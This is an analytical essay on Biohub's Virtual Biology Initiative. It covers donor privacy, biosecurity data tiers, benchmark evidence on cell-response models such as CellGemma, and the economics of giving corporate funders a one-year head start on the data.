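Donor privacy limits how open some of the human cell data can be. The sequenced RNA fragments carry the donor's genetic variants, and a few dozen variants can be enough to identify one person. Archives therefore often publish the table of gene counts but keep the original sequences under controlled access, which requires researchers to apply, explain their project and promise not to identify anyone.

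The tables are safer but not perfectly anonymous. A team led by Gamze Gürsoy of Columbia University showed in 2024 that someone who already had a person's genetic data could often match it to that person's single-cell counts, because common variants raise or lower the activity of particular genes. The risk is small for the T-cell maps, which used three or four healthy volunteers each. It would grow if Biohub measured tissue from thousands of patients, since a match could then reveal a diagnosis. KSL reports that the initiative plans to use spatial transcriptomics, which maps molecular activity inside intact tissue and so requires tissue donors.

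Donors' consent matters as well. Under US rules on federally supported research, consent forms should state, where relevant, that samples may be used for profit and whether donors will share in it. Someone who gave blood for "research" years ago may not have expected three companies to have first use of the results. Biohub can explain the head start in the consent form for samples it collects from now on, but old samples and long-established cell lines are more difficult. The best-known line, HeLa, comes from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient whose doctors took her cells in 1951 without asking her. Since 2013, researchers who want the full HeLa genome from the NIH have had to apply to a group that includes members of her family.

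When Rives says that government-funded work will have no embargo, he can't mean that every file will be open to everyone, because some of the NIH's existing datasets are under controlled access. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled-access archives. A scientist in Shanghai may therefore be able to download a company-funded table after a year, but not some older data that American taxpayers paid for.

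### Data that could aid misuse

Some researchers want limits on biological data because AI models trained on it might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In February 2026 a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* that governments sort new biological data into levels by risk. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small set of experiments that show how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread, cause disease or escape immunity.

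AI developers have already excluded some data of this sort from training. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, its DNA model, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and EvolutionaryScale removed many viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of ESM3. Rives therefore brings to the Virtual Biology Initiative experience of publishing a biological model trained with some sequences deliberately left out.

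Most human-cell data carry much less of this risk. A table of how a T cell responds when a scientist turns down TYK2 helps researchers understand immunity and possible side effects, but it does not show how to make a virus more contagious, which depends mainly on the virus's own genes. Delaying or restricting such tables would greatly hinder medical researchers and give little protection.

Some results would belong in a stricter category, such as records of which altered viruses grow best in infected cells. Measurements of how chemicals kill cells might also help someone search for poisons. In 2022 scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-design program to favor toxic molecules instead of rejecting them, and within six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. Making the molecules would have been much harder than listing them.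 Biohub could handle such cases by reviewing each experiment before releasing its data. The companies' one-year head start does not improve safety by itself, because the full data are released when it ends, whatever they contain.

### The argument over the word "open"

Critics of a head start can argue that data are not open while only paying companies may use them. The Human Genome Project, one of the projects Biohub models itself on, set a much stricter standard. Its leading laboratories agreed in 1996 to put new stretches of DNA sequence online within 24 hours, partly so that nobody could gain an advantage by seeing them first. The NIH has also been moving away from delays. Until July 2025, it let journals keep papers by NIH-funded scientists behind a paywall for up to twelve months, but it now requires free access from the day of publication.

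TIME's *If AI Can Model Cells Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026), an article written from Biohub's perspective, calls the output of the Billion Cells Project a "massive open-source biological dataset". Software developers use "open-source" for code that anyone may use and change under the same licence, and would not normally apply it to something that only a few sponsors can obtain so far.

Rives defended the head start in an interview that Constantin quotes, saying, "We have to have some incentive for commercial players." The public is better off waiting a year for the data if each company would otherwise measure cells in its own laboratory and never publish the results.

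Biohub could add that academic laboratories are often just as slow to release data. They commonly keep it private until their paper comes out, which can take a year or more. The Protein Data Bank, the other precedent that Biohub cited in April, lets scientists deposit a structure and keep it private for up to a year. Those scientists are waiting to publish their own work, though, whereas Biohub's commercial funders have bought early use of other people's work. UK Biobank, a large British health study, is a closer precedent, since it too has given companies exclusive use of data they paid to produce.

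Rives' defence is strongest for experiments that would not happen without company money, since nobody loses access to data that would otherwise not exist. It is weaker for experiments that Biohub would have paid for anyway, because the public would then wait a year for data that it could have had at once. Biohub had committed $500 million before the companies joined. It could show that their $300 million is buying extra data by listing who paid for each dataset and when the funders received it.

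## What data the money will buy, and whether more data make better models

Early access to a dataset is worth paying for only if the data improve models. Biohub plans four main kinds of measurement: pooled perturbation screens, maps of gene activity in intact tissue, large-scale light microscopy and cryo-electron tomography. It has not said how it will divide the companies' $300 million among them. The evidence on whether such data improve models is mixed, and almost all of it comes from perturbation screens.

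### Pooled perturbation screens

A perturbation screen begins with a dish of living cells, usually all of one type. In a Perturb-seq screen, the laboratory adds the guide molecules and waits several days for the effects to spread before it sequences the cells. To test drugs, it puts a different compound in each well of a plate and tags the cells by well. Both methods produce a table of gene counts in which each cell is labeled with what the laboratory did to it.

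The main constraint is the number of cells per intervention, because researchers have to average over many of them. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a screen for the institute's first modelling contest, with about 1,000 cells for each silenced gene and more than 50,000 RNA molecules counted per cell. That count is more than three times the average in the T-cell screen by Moonen and colleagues. Counting more molecules takes more sequencing, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to measure fewer cells if it wants to measure each one more precisely.

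Screens also need cells that survive in a dish and take up the guides. K562, a leukaemia line that laboratories have grown since the 1970s, does both. *CytoWave* (2026), a paper on training models with perturbation data, lists public screens ranging from a few thousand cells to millions, and several of them use K562.

Biologists are often more interested in cells that they can't easily test. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) gives the examples of rare cell types, cells that stop multiplying outside the body, and diseased tissue that behaves differently outside its usual surroundings.

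### Maps of tissue

Spatial transcriptomics maps which genes are active where in a slice of tissue about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. In one method, a laboratory washes the slice with fluorescent probes that stick to the RNA of chosen genes, photographs it, and repeats this with new probes until the sequence of colours at each point identifies the gene. In another, it lays the slice on a surface covered with DNA tags that record position, lets the RNA stick to them, and sequences the result. A researcher could use the map to see whether T cells inside a tumour behave differently from those at its edge.

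The probes locate each molecule precisely but detect only the genes the laboratory chose, usually hundreds or a few thousand. The tagged surfaces cover nearly every gene, but they detect fewer RNA molecules and can mix signals from neighbouring cells. Slicing also cuts through cells, so software has to estimate each cell's boundaries.

The bigger problem for a model of cause and effect is that a patient's tissue usually shows cells only as they were when the surgeon removed them. Researchers can't turn down thousands of genes one at a time in a person's liver. They can do something similar in mice, but on a much smaller scale and in a different species.

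### Microscopy and frozen cells

Light microscopes can follow the same living cell over time, which sequencing can't do. A laboratory makes a few proteins glow, places the cells or a small transparent animal such as a zebrafish embryo under the microscope, and records images for hours or days. Software then traces each cell and measures its shape, movement and brightness. Scientists at the Broad Institute helped develop optical pooled screening, in which the microscope reads each cell's guide as well as its appearance, so researchers can link a silenced gene to a visible change.

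Imaging a cell costs far less than sequencing it, but each image shows only a few kinds of molecule because most microscopes can distinguish only about four to six colours at a time. Sequencing covers thousands of genes. Strong light also damages living cells, and thick tissue scatters light. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, roughly 40 times the width of a typical protein.

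Cryo-electron tomography can show the proteins themselves. A laboratory freezes cells so quickly that the water in them doesn't form crystals, then uses a beam of ions to thin each cell to a sheet perhaps 150 nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs the sheet from a series of angles, and a computer combines the pictures into a three-dimensional image. To reach near-atomic detail, researchers usually average images of many copies of the same structure, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins.

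Each sheet is a slice of one dead cell, about a hundredth of the cell's thickness, and a laboratory might collect a few dozen sheets in a day. The images are faint because a stronger electron beam would destroy the sample, and most proteins are too small or too rare to recognise in them. The method could show how molecules fit together inside a cell, which RNA counts don't show, but it won't supply billions of training examples.

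A model could learn from all four kinds of data, but a single cell can rarely go through more than one or two of the procedures. Developers will therefore have to match data from different cells, for example a sequenced liver cell and another liver cell imaged under a microscope. That is difficult unless the laboratories that study them describe cells in the same way, which is another reason for Biohub's common labels.

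### How many cells the field has

Rives said in October that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells, and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions, KSL reports. In April he had told Axios that most current datasets covered about a billion cells, and that he hoped for at least ten times as many. His two figures for current data differ severalfold, perhaps because the total depends on what one includes. Public collections overlap, so adding them up counts some cells twice.

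Most of these cells come from catalogues of cells that were not deliberately altered. Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), a company blog post, says that Arc trained its State model on 167 million unaltered cells and more than 100 million altered ones. The largest public source of altered cells is Tahoe-100M, which Tahoe Therapeutics released in 2025. The company exposed 50 cancer cell lines to about 1,100 drug treatments, counting each dose of a drug as a separate treatment. The 100 million cells average roughly 1,800 for each combination of cell line and treatment.

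Biohub's Billion Cells Project is meant to be ten times the size of Tahoe-100M. It began in 2025 and coordinates 17 projects at institutions that include MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Genome Institute of Singapore, according to Biohub. Its corporate partners are 10x Genomics, which sells equipment for separating and tagging cells, and Ultima Genomics, which makes sequencing machines. A billion cells would be about 45 times the size of the project's first instalment, the T-cell map.

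### What $300 million would buy

Single-cell sequencing has two main costs. The first is separating and tagging the cells, for which suppliers have advertised prices of around a cent per cell in very large experiments. The second is reads, the short stretches of sequence that a machine produces. Ultima advertised about 24 cents per million reads in 2025. At a common depth of 20,000 reads per cell, that adds about half a cent per cell.

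A screen also needs guides, cell culture, robots, staff and repeats of failed runs. Ten cents per cell is a cautious round estimate of the full cost, though the true cost will depend heavily on the type of cell, because fresh tissue from patients costs more to obtain than K562 cells cost to grow.

| Full cost per cell | Cells for $300 million | Cost of a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 3 billion | $100 billion |
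| 1 cent | 30 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.03 cents | 1 trillion | $300 million |

At 10 cents per cell, Biohub could measure 3 billion cells if it spent all of the companies' money on screens. That is enough for about 136 maps the size of the T-cell map, and it reaches the "billions" that Rives wants. To measure a trillion cells for the same money, the price would have to fall by a factor of more than 300.

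Cheaper preparation alone can't bring the price down that far. At Ultima's 2025 price, 0.03 cents buys only about 1,250 reads, even if everything else is free, and that is too few to detect most of the active genes in a cell. Sequencing a trillion cells therefore depends on another large drop in sequencing costs. Biohub could reach a trillion sooner with microscopes, but it would get much less information about each cell. It therefore makes sense for Biohub to spend so much of its own $400 million on new instruments.

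Even 3 billion cells would cover only 150 combinations of cell type and condition. Each combination takes 20 million cells, if each of the 20,000 genes is turned down in 1,000 cells. Biohub will have to choose between studying a few cell types thoroughly and studying many cell types with a selection of genes. Research on existing models gives some guidance.

### Simple arithmetic against deep learning

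*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compares seven deep-learning models with baselines simple enough to calculate on a spreadsheet. Five of the seven are foundation models, which developers train on a broad collection of data, in this case from millions of cells, and then adapt to particular tasks.

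One test used K562 cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the remaining 62 pairs. The baseline used no pairs at all. For genes A and B, it simply added the two separate effects, with activity measured on a logarithmic scale:

activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in control cells

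Over the 1,000 most active genes and five random divisions of the data, every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum.

Adding the separate effects of two genes can't predict interactions, such as when the two together do much more than that sum. Biologists would particularly like a model to find these interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. The deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change.

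The team also tested how well models predicted the effect of turning down a gene that was never turned down in the training data. None consistently beat the average response in the training data, or a linear model that represented each gene with ten numbers.

However, one result supports Biohub's plan. The linear model outperformed every other method once the team gave it information from a perturbation screen of another cell line. Training on catalogues of unaltered cells had helped only slightly. This suggests that perturbation data are more useful per cell, though the team used only four datasets, all from long-established cell lines. The team also ran the models mostly on default settings, after asking their developers to check the code.

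Other groups found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) presents a simple baseline that beat the leading deep learning models. All three authors work at Pfizer, the kind of company that Biohub hopes will fund it next. *Systema*, which proposes a new way to evaluate predictions, reports that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on data from ten experiments.

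Earlier papers had reached more favorable conclusions partly because they chose easier comparisons. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023) tested their model's single-gene predictions against an older deep-learning model, a simple gene network and a prediction of no change. They did not test against the average effect of the other perturbations, which later proved hard to beat.

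### The dispute over scoring

Defenders of deep learning reply that the scoring methods are flawed. Suppose turning down a gene changes the activity of 20 genes out of 1,000. A prediction of no change is right for the other 980, so it scores well when the error is averaged over all 1,000, even though it misses all 20 changes. Many perturbations also have similar side effects, such as slower growth, so a model can score well by predicting the typical response every time, without learning what any particular gene does.

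In late 2025 a team that included scientists from Shift Bioscience, a British biotechnology company, argued that several common scores barely distinguish an almost perfect prediction from a plain average. The team found that deep models beat the average on scores that do distinguish the two. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review article, describes benchmarks on both sides and concludes that "the jury is still out".

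The reply is a good argument against the view that deep models have learned nothing, but it gives less support to the claim that they can replace experiments. A drug company can already look up what happened when someone reduced the same gene's activity in another cell line, so a model is useful to the company only if its predictions are more accurate than those based on that earlier result.

### Arc's contests

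The Arc Institute's contests come closer to this practical test, because entrants predict experiments whose results they haven't seen. For the 2025 contest, Arc reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training, and asked entrants to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted entries.

Almost all of them did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes, as Arc Institute acknowledged. The leading teams concentrated on the other two scores, which measured how well they told perturbations apart and identified the genes that responded. BioMap Research won by combining a deep network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

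*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that entrants could multiply their scores by transforming the numbers, such as by increasing their variance. In some cases this made random data score higher than the best models.

Small models also did well. The team that finished 14th trained its model in minutes, one member wrote in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*. Turbine came third on a broader set of seven scores with an entry it called Mean Predictors. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top* argues that, with relevant data, predictions of some effects can match laboratory results almost as closely as repeated experiments match each other.

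Arc made the 2026 contest harder. Entrants received only unaltered cells from cell lines they had never seen perturbed, along with a list of genes, and had to predict what turning down each gene would do. The final ranking combined six scores, to make loopholes harder to exploit. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these results:

| Place | Team | Score | Main data |
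|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of perturbed cells, covering more than 200 cell lines |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team, from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | Private and public screens, with more than 37 million cells |

Illumina is well ahead in the contest, while only 0.0198 separates second place from seventh. Illumina (2026) credited its atlas in the headline of its announcement. The atlas probably helped, but Illumina also had its own statistical method for deciding which past experiments to trust, so the contest can't show how much of the lead came from data. Illumina makes sequencing machines, so it gains if other laboratories conclude that they need more sequencing.

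FlowState's result is more relevant to Biohub's plans. Its two members, who had no laboratory, beat Xaira, which had a large foundation model and private data. They spent much of their effort reconciling gene names and experimental methods across studies, so Biohub's work on common formats could improve models even before the initiative measures any new cells.

### What the 2026 entries still got wrong

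The leading teams took measured responses from cells that had already been studied and adjusted them for the new cell line. Public screens of K562 already covered 277 of the 300 genes in the final test, and other public data covered nearly all of them.

Turning down the same gene can have different effects in an immune cell and a tumour cell. In Arc's experiments, responses to the same gene in different cell lines had an average similarity of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical. The ten best models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they underestimated how much responses differ between cell lines.

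The models also predicted too many changes. A typical intervention significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Entries did worse on U-87MG, a brain-cancer line, than on the other two test lines. The median intervention in U-87MG altered 102 genes.

A scientist who used such predictions to look for side effects would chase hundreds of false leads. DeepTech深科技 reports that David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, said current models did not yet add much to real measurements from another cell line.

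### CellGemma

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind announced CellGemma, a language model that makes clear progress on the benchmarks. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned from more than 564 million cell profiles, followed by further training on 15,905 perturbations across 235 cell lines. CellGemma predicts only how a response differs from the average, so it gains nothing by repeating the typical response.

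Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can do. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered an average of 49% of the signal achievable within that limit. A baseline that predicted the average response recovered 33%, and the best published model that could attempt a similar range of tests recovered 31%.

CellGemma's lead over the average depends on the task. For unseen drugs in the Tahoe data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the measurements, compared with 0.26 for the average. For unseen genes in the stem cells from Arc's 2025 contest, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.11. Both of CellGemma's correlations are low enough that a biologist would still need to do the experiment.

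The team also used the model to choose experiments. *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) presents the model's main purpose as helping researchers decide which cancer treatments to pursue. Doctors can engineer a patient's T cells to attack cells that carry a chosen protein, but the treatment works poorly when a tumour has too little of that protein. The team chose GPNMB, a protein on the surface of some cancer cells, and used the model to search 15,000 compounds and every gene for changes that might raise it in thyroid cancer cells. They then tested candidates in the laboratory.

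Some compounds did raise levels of the protein and helped engineered T cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. None of these perturbations was in the data used to train or evaluate the model. This result is better evidence that the model is useful than a benchmark score would be, because a model that is often wrong can still help researchers if it finds a few good compounds among 15,000. However, one success with one protein doesn't show how often the approach will work.

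Researchers still develop simple methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, bases the claim in its title on four datasets. It compared the calibration with older deep models but not with CellGemma. At the end of 2026, the best model clearly beats an average on a broad range of tests, and virtual screens have begun to suggest useful experiments. The main weakness is still predicting what is distinctive about an unfamiliar cell.

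### How accuracy changes with more data

Developers of language models rely on scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's error falls as they add parameters and training text. With a similar law for cells, Biohub could work out how much data to buy. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, points out that without one, researchers can't tell whether data, computing power or measurement noise is limiting their models.

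Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, fitted such a law by training models of five sizes on different numbers of cells. They found that

L = 2.90 + 20,500 / N^0.81 + 4,280 / D^0.57

where L is the error in predicting cells that the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training cells. The formula predicted the error in four further training runs to within 0.5%. The constant 2.90 is the error that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size.

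The last term is the error that more data can still remove. It is about 0.12 at 100 million cells, 0.03 at a billion and less than 0.01 at 10 billion. Each tenfold increase in data removes nearly three-quarters of it, so the absolute gains soon become small. Sharipov and colleagues trained on at most about a billion cells, counting repeats, so the figure for 10 billion is an extrapolation. They also kept the mix of tissues and cell types fixed, so the formula describes the effect of adding more cells of the same kinds. Adding new kinds could reduce the error much more.

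A lower L doesn't guarantee better predictions of what an intervention does, either. The team trained the model only on a collection of unaltered cells. As training went on, the model's error on that collection kept falling, but its error on control cells from a perturbation benchmark, which an experimenter might care about, fell briefly and then rose.

Three other groups found that models of cells stopped improving well before they had used all the available data, and blamed a lack of variety in the data. One of these groups, Dibaeinia and colleagues, titled their paper *Virtual cells need context, not just scale*. Sharipov and colleagues answer that some of those models may have been too small to benefit from more data. They accept that a lack of variety could still limit predictions of perturbations, because their own law doesn't cover such predictions.

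Larger models do not reliably make better predictions. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that predictions of how blood cells respond did not improve steadily with model size or computing power.

These studies suggest that Biohub would benefit most from more varied data. Another billion K562 cells would probably add little, while the same number spread over dozens of cell types that nobody has yet screened could teach a model how responses differ between cells, which the 2026 contest entries got wrong. A target of billions or trillions of cells is therefore a poor measure of progress, and the number of different cell types, donors and interventions would be a better one.

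### Whether data are the bottleneck

Rives believes the field lacks data more than anything else. Benchmark results partly support him. Perturbation data from a second cell line improved the linear model in 2025, and the team with the broadest private atlas won Arc's contest in 2026. No model can learn how a rare type of neuron responds to a drug if nobody has measured anything similar.

Noise is the main rival explanation. Wang and colleagues note that repeated experiments often agree only modestly, especially when an intervention has a weak effect. Most interventions do, as the T-cell screen by Moonen and colleagues showed. More cells per intervention can average out random noise, but they can't correct an error that affects every cell in the same way. Cell counts also vary between interventions, and an average over 50 cells is much less reliable than one over 1,000. Turbine's *Correcting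 Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) reports gains from correcting existing data for this problem.

RNA may also be the wrong thing to measure for some purposes. Turbine compares RNA to a fingerprint of a cell's hidden state, and argues that developers should test models on the outcome that matters, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell. Biohub's spending on microscopes and tomography partly addresses this objection, because those instruments record more than RNA. But it leaves less money for the perturbation screens that have helped models so far.

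Model design also matters. Google DeepMind built CellGemma before the Virtual Biology Initiative had delivered any data, and improved greatly on earlier models by changing what the model predicts as well as by training it on more cells. If designs keep improving this quickly, researchers may be able to build better models with existing data. Better designs would also extract more from whatever data Biohub produces, so new measurements would still be useful.

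On balance, models seem to be limited by a shortage of varied perturbation data, not of cells in general. The case for the initiative is good if Biohub spends the money on unfamiliar cells, carefully repeated experiments and common data formats, but weak if it mainly adds to the total number of cells.

### Biohub's five-year forecast

Rives forecasts accurate predictive models by about October 2031, though he told Reuters the work would normally take decades. Once the first dataset arrives, Biohub and its partners will have roughly four years to collect most of the data, train models on them and check the predictions.

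The forecast is hard to assess because Rives did not define "accurate". Nicole Kleinstreuer of the NIH set a very high standard in Biohub's October announcement when she spoke of models that could predict how any cell responds to an intervention. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that such models are close. A more modest goal would be a model that reliably beats the best available measurement from a similar cell. CellGemma's results make that look likely before 2031 for common cell lines and for drugs that resemble known ones. Rare cells, combinations of several genes and tissue in living patients will probably take longer.

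Rives has also been more confident about scaling than the evidence allows. In April he told Axios that a model's predictions become exponentially more useful as the data grow, though he admitted that the rate of improvement was unknown. But in the law that Sharipov and colleagues fitted, each extra billion cells reduces error by less than the one before. Even a slow fall in error can make a model suddenly more useful if it reaches the point where scientists start to trust the predictions, as happened with AlphaFold and protein structures, but nobody knows how low the error must be for cells.

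Biohub could test its forecast as soon as it has the first dataset. It could train the same model on 10, 50 and 150 cell types, keeping the total number of cells constant, and compare the accuracy of the predictions for cell types left out of training. If accuracy is still rising at 150, the funders have good reason to pay for more. If it levels off at 50, Biohub should put more of the money into better measurements.

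## Why competitors would pay for data that all of them will share

Once Biohub publishes the data, OpenAI, Anthropic and every drug company could train models on them without having paid anything. Meta and Google DeepMind are both paying, even though either could have let the other pay and downloaded the results a year later.

### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier can't easily keep anyone from using. A published dataset qualifies because downloads don't use it up and Biohub can't charge for a file that anyone may copy. During the exclusive year, Biohub can still refuse access, which makes the data what economists call a club good. The commercial funders are in effect paying to get the data a year before the public does.

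Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because they bear the whole cost and others get much of the benefit. Around 1960, the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument about research, and it is still the standard argument for why governments and charities should fund basic science.

Free-riding means using a shared resource without helping to pay for it. It isn't improper here, since Biohub wants as many people as possible to use the data, but every company faces the same temptation to do it. Suppose three companies can each pay $100 million to fund a third of a dataset, and the whole dataset would be worth $200 million to each of them. These numbers, like the others in the examples below, are invented.

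| | The other two pay | The other two don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | Gains $100 million | Loses $33 million |
| The company doesn't pay | Gains $133 million | Gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the company is $33 million better off keeping its money. If all three reason this way, nobody pays and each misses a gain of $100 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

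### A rule for when a company should pay

Paying can still make sense if it brings the company something that free-riders don't get, such as a head start. A company should pay when

h + d × v > c

where v is the value to it of the whole public dataset, d is the share of the dataset that exists only because it paid, h is the value of the head start and c is its cost. The rest of the dataset does not affect the decision, because the company gets it either way.

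In the example, v is $200 million, d is one third and c is $100 million. The company therefore gains data worth about $67 million to it by paying, which is about $33 million less than it pays. It should pay only if the head start is worth more than that difference.

The answer depends heavily on d. If Biohub would fill the gap from its own funds, d is zero and the head start has to be worth the full $100 million. If Biohub will begin only once all three companies have signed, d is 1 for each of them. Each then gets $200 million of value for $100 million, so it doesn't need a head start. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they collect pledges only if a project reaches its target.

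Common ownership also weakens the temptation to free-ride. Suppose Alphabet decided for both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Their combined $200 million would fund two-thirds of a dataset worth $400 million to the pair. That share would be worth about $267 million to them, so Alphabet would gain more than it paid even without a head start. In practice, Isomorphic's outside investors would object.

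Zuckerberg may count the benefit to Biohub as well as to Meta, which would make paying more attractive. But if he and Chan would otherwise have made up the shortfall themselves, Meta gets no extra data by paying.

### What happens to the head start as more companies join

Biohub plans to approach drug companies next, and each one that joins will reduce the advantage the others get from early access. Only one company can patent a particular molecule, so the more companies have early access, the fewer molecules each will be first to claim.

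Suppose early access is worth $105 million in total and the funders share that value equally. How a new funder affects the others then depends on how Biohub uses the new money. In the third column of the table below, each funder still pays $100 million and the dataset grows with every new funder. In the fourth, the funders split a fixed bill of $300 million.

| Funders | Head start for each ($ million) | Shortfall if each pays $100 million ($ million) | Shortfall if they split $300 million ($ million) |
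|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 33.3 | 10.0 |

With three funders, the head start is worth just enough to each company to cover the shortfall. If a fourth company adds $100 million, the dataset grows, but the value of each company's head start falls to $26 million, and paying no longer makes sense for any of them. If the fourth company's money instead reduces what the others pay, the head start still covers the shortfall, even with ten funders. Biohub may therefore have to choose between a larger dataset and a lower price per company.

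The table assumes the value of early discoveries stays at $105 million however large the dataset becomes. That would be about right if most of the promising drug targets were in the cells Biohub measured first. If their value instead grew as fast as the dataset, each company's head start would stay at $35 million.

A new member also won't hurt every funder equally. A large drug company competes directly with Isomorphic but hardly at all with Meta. Biohub could protect the existing funders by giving newcomers early access only to the datasets they help pay for, though this would split the funders into several small groups.

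Part of the head start's value may grow as others join. If Alphabet's companies have the data and Meta does not, Meta is a year behind. Paying gives Meta no lead over Alphabet, but it keeps Meta from falling behind. A drug company might join for the same reason once two or three of its competitors have.

### Sharing a cost that no company would bear alone

The parties talk most openly about cost-sharing. In April Biohub called the work "an undertaking far larger than any one organization", and in October Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said it was beyond any single organisation.

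The long-term goal of a trillion cells would cost $100 billion at ten cents each, which no company would spend on a dataset. But any of the three companies could fund the present $300 million deal alone. Even Isomorphic Labs, the smallest, announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, six weeks after the deal (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Pooling avoids waste. If three companies each spent $100 million on separate private screens of liver cells, they might measure much the same thing three times. With a joint budget, they could study three times as many cell types. The previous section's evidence suggests that models need this variety more than anything else.

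However, a company could instead spend its $100 million on private data and still download whatever the others publish. It would have as much data as if it had joined, and its rivals would have less. To join anyway, the company must believe that Biohub can produce something the company couldn't produce itself, or that the others would withdraw if it stayed out.

Four months before the deal, in the No Priors podcast episode *Biohub* (June 2026), Zuckerberg called data an even greater constraint than computing. He said there wasn't "some factory somewhere that you can pay to produce the data". He argued that scientists first had to invent new ways of observing cells, and that tools this complicated take ten to fifteen years to build. He was explaining why Biohub is a nonprofit and not a start-up, but his argument also gives an outside company a reason to pay Biohub instead of building its own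 laboratory.

The argument works well for cryo-electron tomography and new microscopes, but it is weaker for perturbation screens, which companies such as Illumina and Xaira already run.

Biohub's insistence on a head start suggests that sharing the cost was not enough to bring the companies in. If it had been, they would probably have made their payments conditional on one another, and nobody would have needed early access. They did announce their commitments together, but that may just have been convenient for publicity.

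### The head start and the lesson of Celera

Biohub's account supports this explanation best. Rives defended the embargo as an incentive for companies, and Reuters gave the same reason in its report on KSL. However, these explanations come from the organisation receiving the money and from a reporter, not from the funders. Jaderberg's October statement focused on the scale of the work, not on early access.

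During the race to sequence the human genome, companies paid for data that would soon be free. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) studies Celera, a private company that began sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, while the public Human Genome Project was still under way and had promised to finish by 2003. Celera used contracts to control commercial use of its sequence for each gene until the public project had sequenced that gene. Companies paid substantial fees for Celera's data and had to negotiate a licence for any product based on them, even though they knew the genes would be free within two years.

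Williams also measured how much those restrictions hindered everyone else. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes under its terms for some period. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects health or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

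Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams ran two further tests. One followed the same genes before and after Celera lost control of them. The other compared Celera genes that became free early with those that became free late, since the order in which they became free did not seem to depend on how promising they were. Overall, Celera's terms appear to have reduced later research and product development by 20–30%, and the effect lasted after the genes became free.

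The 20–30% figure can't safely be applied directly to cell data, because Biohub's terms differ from Celera's. From 2001, anyone could look at Celera's sequence, with restrictions on commercial use. Outsiders won't see Biohub's data at all during the embargo, but the embargo should last one year instead of up to two, and Biohub is not known to be asking for a share of later products. Still, the study suggests that even a short delay can have lasting effects, perhaps because scientists settle on whatever they can study first.

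Celera may still have done more good than harm. Many observers think that competition from Celera sped up the public project, and the benefit of sequencing every gene earlier could outweigh the harm of less research on 6% of them. The same trade-off applies to Biohub's head start.

Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera might have served the public better than its restrictions. Biohub could similarly match what companies pay, adding $1 for every $2 in the invented example. Each company would then pay $67 million, still create a third of the dataset and break even with no head start. A slightly more generous match would make paying worthwhile and give the public the data at once, at a cost to Biohub of a little over $100 million. Biohub may have judged that it could get more data by offering a year's exclusivity and keeping that money for experiments.

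In a more recent study, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein estimated how much being first is worth by using the Protein Data Bank to find scientists racing to determine the same protein structure. Those whose rivals published first received about a fifth fewer citations. An academic who comes second still gets most of the credit, but a drug company may earn nothing if a rival has patented the molecule. A year's lead should therefore matter much more to a company designing medicines than to one that mainly publishes models.

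### Influence over what Biohub measures

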